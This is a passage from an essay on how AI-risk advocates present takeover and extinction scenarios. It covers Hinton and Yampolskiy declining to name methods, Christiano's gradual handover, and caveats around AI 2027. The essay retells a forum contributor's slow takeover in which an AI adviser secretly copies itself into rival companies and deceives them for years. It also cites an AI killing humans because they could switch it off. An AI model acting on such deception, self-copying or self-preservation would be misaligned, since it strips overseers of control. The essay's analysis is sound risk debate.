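Some well-known researchers prefer not to start this kind of discussion. According to shanzson, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, considers it pointless to debate how a superintelligence would kill everyone, because knowing that it could is reason enough not to build it. Yampolskiy took a similar position in the interview where he compared humanity to a dog. He said people can talk about viruses because they have experienced them, but what an AI capable of new physics might devise "is beyond me".

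Even while refusing to name a mechanism, Yampolskiy mentioned viruses as the human equivalent of the dog's idea about biting, and a listener could easily remember only that he had warned about viruses.

Refusing to discuss methods also tends to turn the conversation to motives. Steven Bartlett, who interviewed Yampolskiy, said he wouldn't get into a car that had a 1% chance of killing him. Someone who thinks like this needs to know whether the chance is 1% or one in a billion, and a reason to expect an attack may matter more to them than a method. A commenter on shanzson's post asked for a compelling argument that a superintelligence would want to kill people.

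Shanzson first replied that the reason didn't matter, then offered two. An AI might remove humans because they could switch it off, or it might kill them as a side effect of its research. To illustrate the second, shanzson suggested nanotechnology, tiny black holes and changes to the atmosphere. These are among the least convincing methods anyone has proposed, although the post had called it pointless to debate methods. On the TED stage, Yudkowsky also refused to describe a method at first, then answered when the host asked again. A speaker who plans to decline should probably still have one good example ready.

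### Takeover without new technology

Some advocates avoid the trouble with nanotechnology by leaving out new inventions. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* sets aside the usual argument about superintelligence and imagines AIs with roughly human abilities in research and planning. It asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. This deliberately odd supposition separates the question of who would win from that of why there would be a fight. The argument also doesn't need the chess comparison, since these AIs would have to win by cooperating rather than by outthinking everyone.

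In a slower version associated with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, people hand more and more decisions to AIs trained to score well on whatever is easy to measure, until nobody can follow what is happening in the world without an AI's help. Yudkowsky and Soares list a similar path among the alternatives to Sable, in which progress never jumps, people patch each problem as it appears, and everything is mostly fine until, one ordinary day, the AIs could cut humans out if they tried.

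One forum contributor worked out such a takeover in detail to show that it could be boring. An AI company relies on an AI adviser it doesn't really understand. The adviser keeps supplying advances and secretly puts copies of itself into rival companies' systems. It then encourages everyone to build robots, first for business and later for the army, and countries that hesitate fall behind. Eventually people can check on the economy only through screens that the AI controls. The contributor thought the process could take 20 years and that automating the economy was the hard part, because after that an AI would have many ways to kill people if it wanted to.

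This account avoids several objections. It makes no claims that a chemist could refute. The need for experiments doesn't delay the AI, because companies do the work willingly and at their own expense. The AI doesn't have to survive without human maintainers until robots have replaced them, and it can take over without killing anyone.

However, it does require some unusual skills. In the contributor's version, the adviser breaks into every leading AI company and fools all of them for years. The contributor also suggested that the companies' AIs might develop similar goals or bribe one another, but that brings back Davidson's question about why none of them would side with humans. Both versions rely on exotic powers of deception and cooperation instead of exotic technology, and such powers are harder for critics to rule out and for advocates to demonstrate.

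A slow takeover also gives people longer to notice it. Collier observes that even supporters of *AI 2027* expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over years, with plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving. An advocate can answer that people might notice and still fail to stop it, particularly when every company that slows down loses money. That answer depends on business and politics rather than on how clever the AI is.

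Another objection is that complicated systems nobody controls are normal. The Reason reviewer points out that no individual fully understands or directs a market, yet markets have brought enormous prosperity. This is a stronger reply to the gradual account than to Sable, because handing decisions to AIs could look like ordinary economic growth for a long time. But the comparison weakens once AIs can do nearly all the work. Markets have had to serve people partly because people were the workers and the customers, and an economy run by and for AIs would not need human workers or customers.

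The contributor's historical example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which needed only better weapons, disease and a fragile political order. The Spanish also had many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. That makes the example more relevant, since an AI that started with nothing would need human allies too, but it also shows how much the conquest depended on people's choices.

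### Caveats that get lost

Combining the answers works only if the audience hears both parts, and in *AI 2027* one of them was easy to miss. Its creators stated in a footnote that they were uncertain about dates and that most of them did not expect events to move quite as fast as in the scenario. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that this caveat should have been more visible, and predicts a backlash from people who take the scenario as a firm forecast.

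When Buterin questioned the scenario's speed, Kokotajlo wrote that he felt bad for not mentioning the uncertainty more often. Another commenter reminded him that he had called it *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replied that one colleague had wanted "AI 2028" and another "AI Endgame", and that he should have listened. "AI Endgame" would have been a better choice, because readers who know only the current title will consider the scenario refuted if 2027 passes uneventfully, regardless of the footnote.

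Yudkowsky and Soares handled this better with their story, because anyone who quotes its title, "One Extinction Scenario", also quotes the caveat. The book's title has no caveat, and their fuller explanations are on a website that most readers of the book will probably never open. The video retelling has the same weakness. Its companion web page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several critiques, including the essay by Barnett and colleagues, and to sources on how realistic the story is, but a viewer who sees only a one-minute extract gets none of these.

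For a short clip, it is safest to put the qualification and the example in one sentence, such as "it could use a disease, as a human attacker might, but it would probably find something better". An editor can still cut the whole sentence, but can't easily keep one part without the other.

### Examples that people keep to themselves

Some advocates have examples that they won't share. One forum commenter claimed to have a few very specific and quite plausible scenarios for the end of the world, but had kept quiet for fear of making them more likely. The commenter also recognized that discussions of AI risk are less persuasive without detailed scenarios, and asked when the benefit of speaking would outweigh the danger.

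Someone replied that it already did. Governments and technology companies pay people to imagine disasters, so the commenter's ideas were probably not new, and publishing them might lead to protective laws. The same person added that 99.9999999% of the audience could not carry out such a plan even if they devoted their lives to it.

Taken literally, that leaves about eight people who could. If the plan requires control of the first superintelligence, those eight probably know about it already. If it involves an engineered disease, eight is far too many, and publishing might give the idea to one who hadn't thought of it. Whether to publish depends on who could use the idea. It is safe to describe an AI's slow rise through ordinary business, because no lone attacker could copy it, but it isn't safe to describe a laboratory method.

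This caution predictably distorts the public debate. If people hold back their most practical ideas, the remaining examples tend to be vague, far-fetched or already well defended against, and critics who refute them learn little about the ones they haven't seen. But a sceptic can't tell whether an advocate has a strong secret example, a weak one or none, and advocates in all three positions have a reason to hint at something worse.

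Advocates can still argue much of their case without giving the dangerous details. RAND's team listed the abilities an AI would need and the hardest steps of a plague scenario without having to explain how to make a pathogen. Critics can check such a list and governments can act on it, but an attacker learns almost nothing from it.
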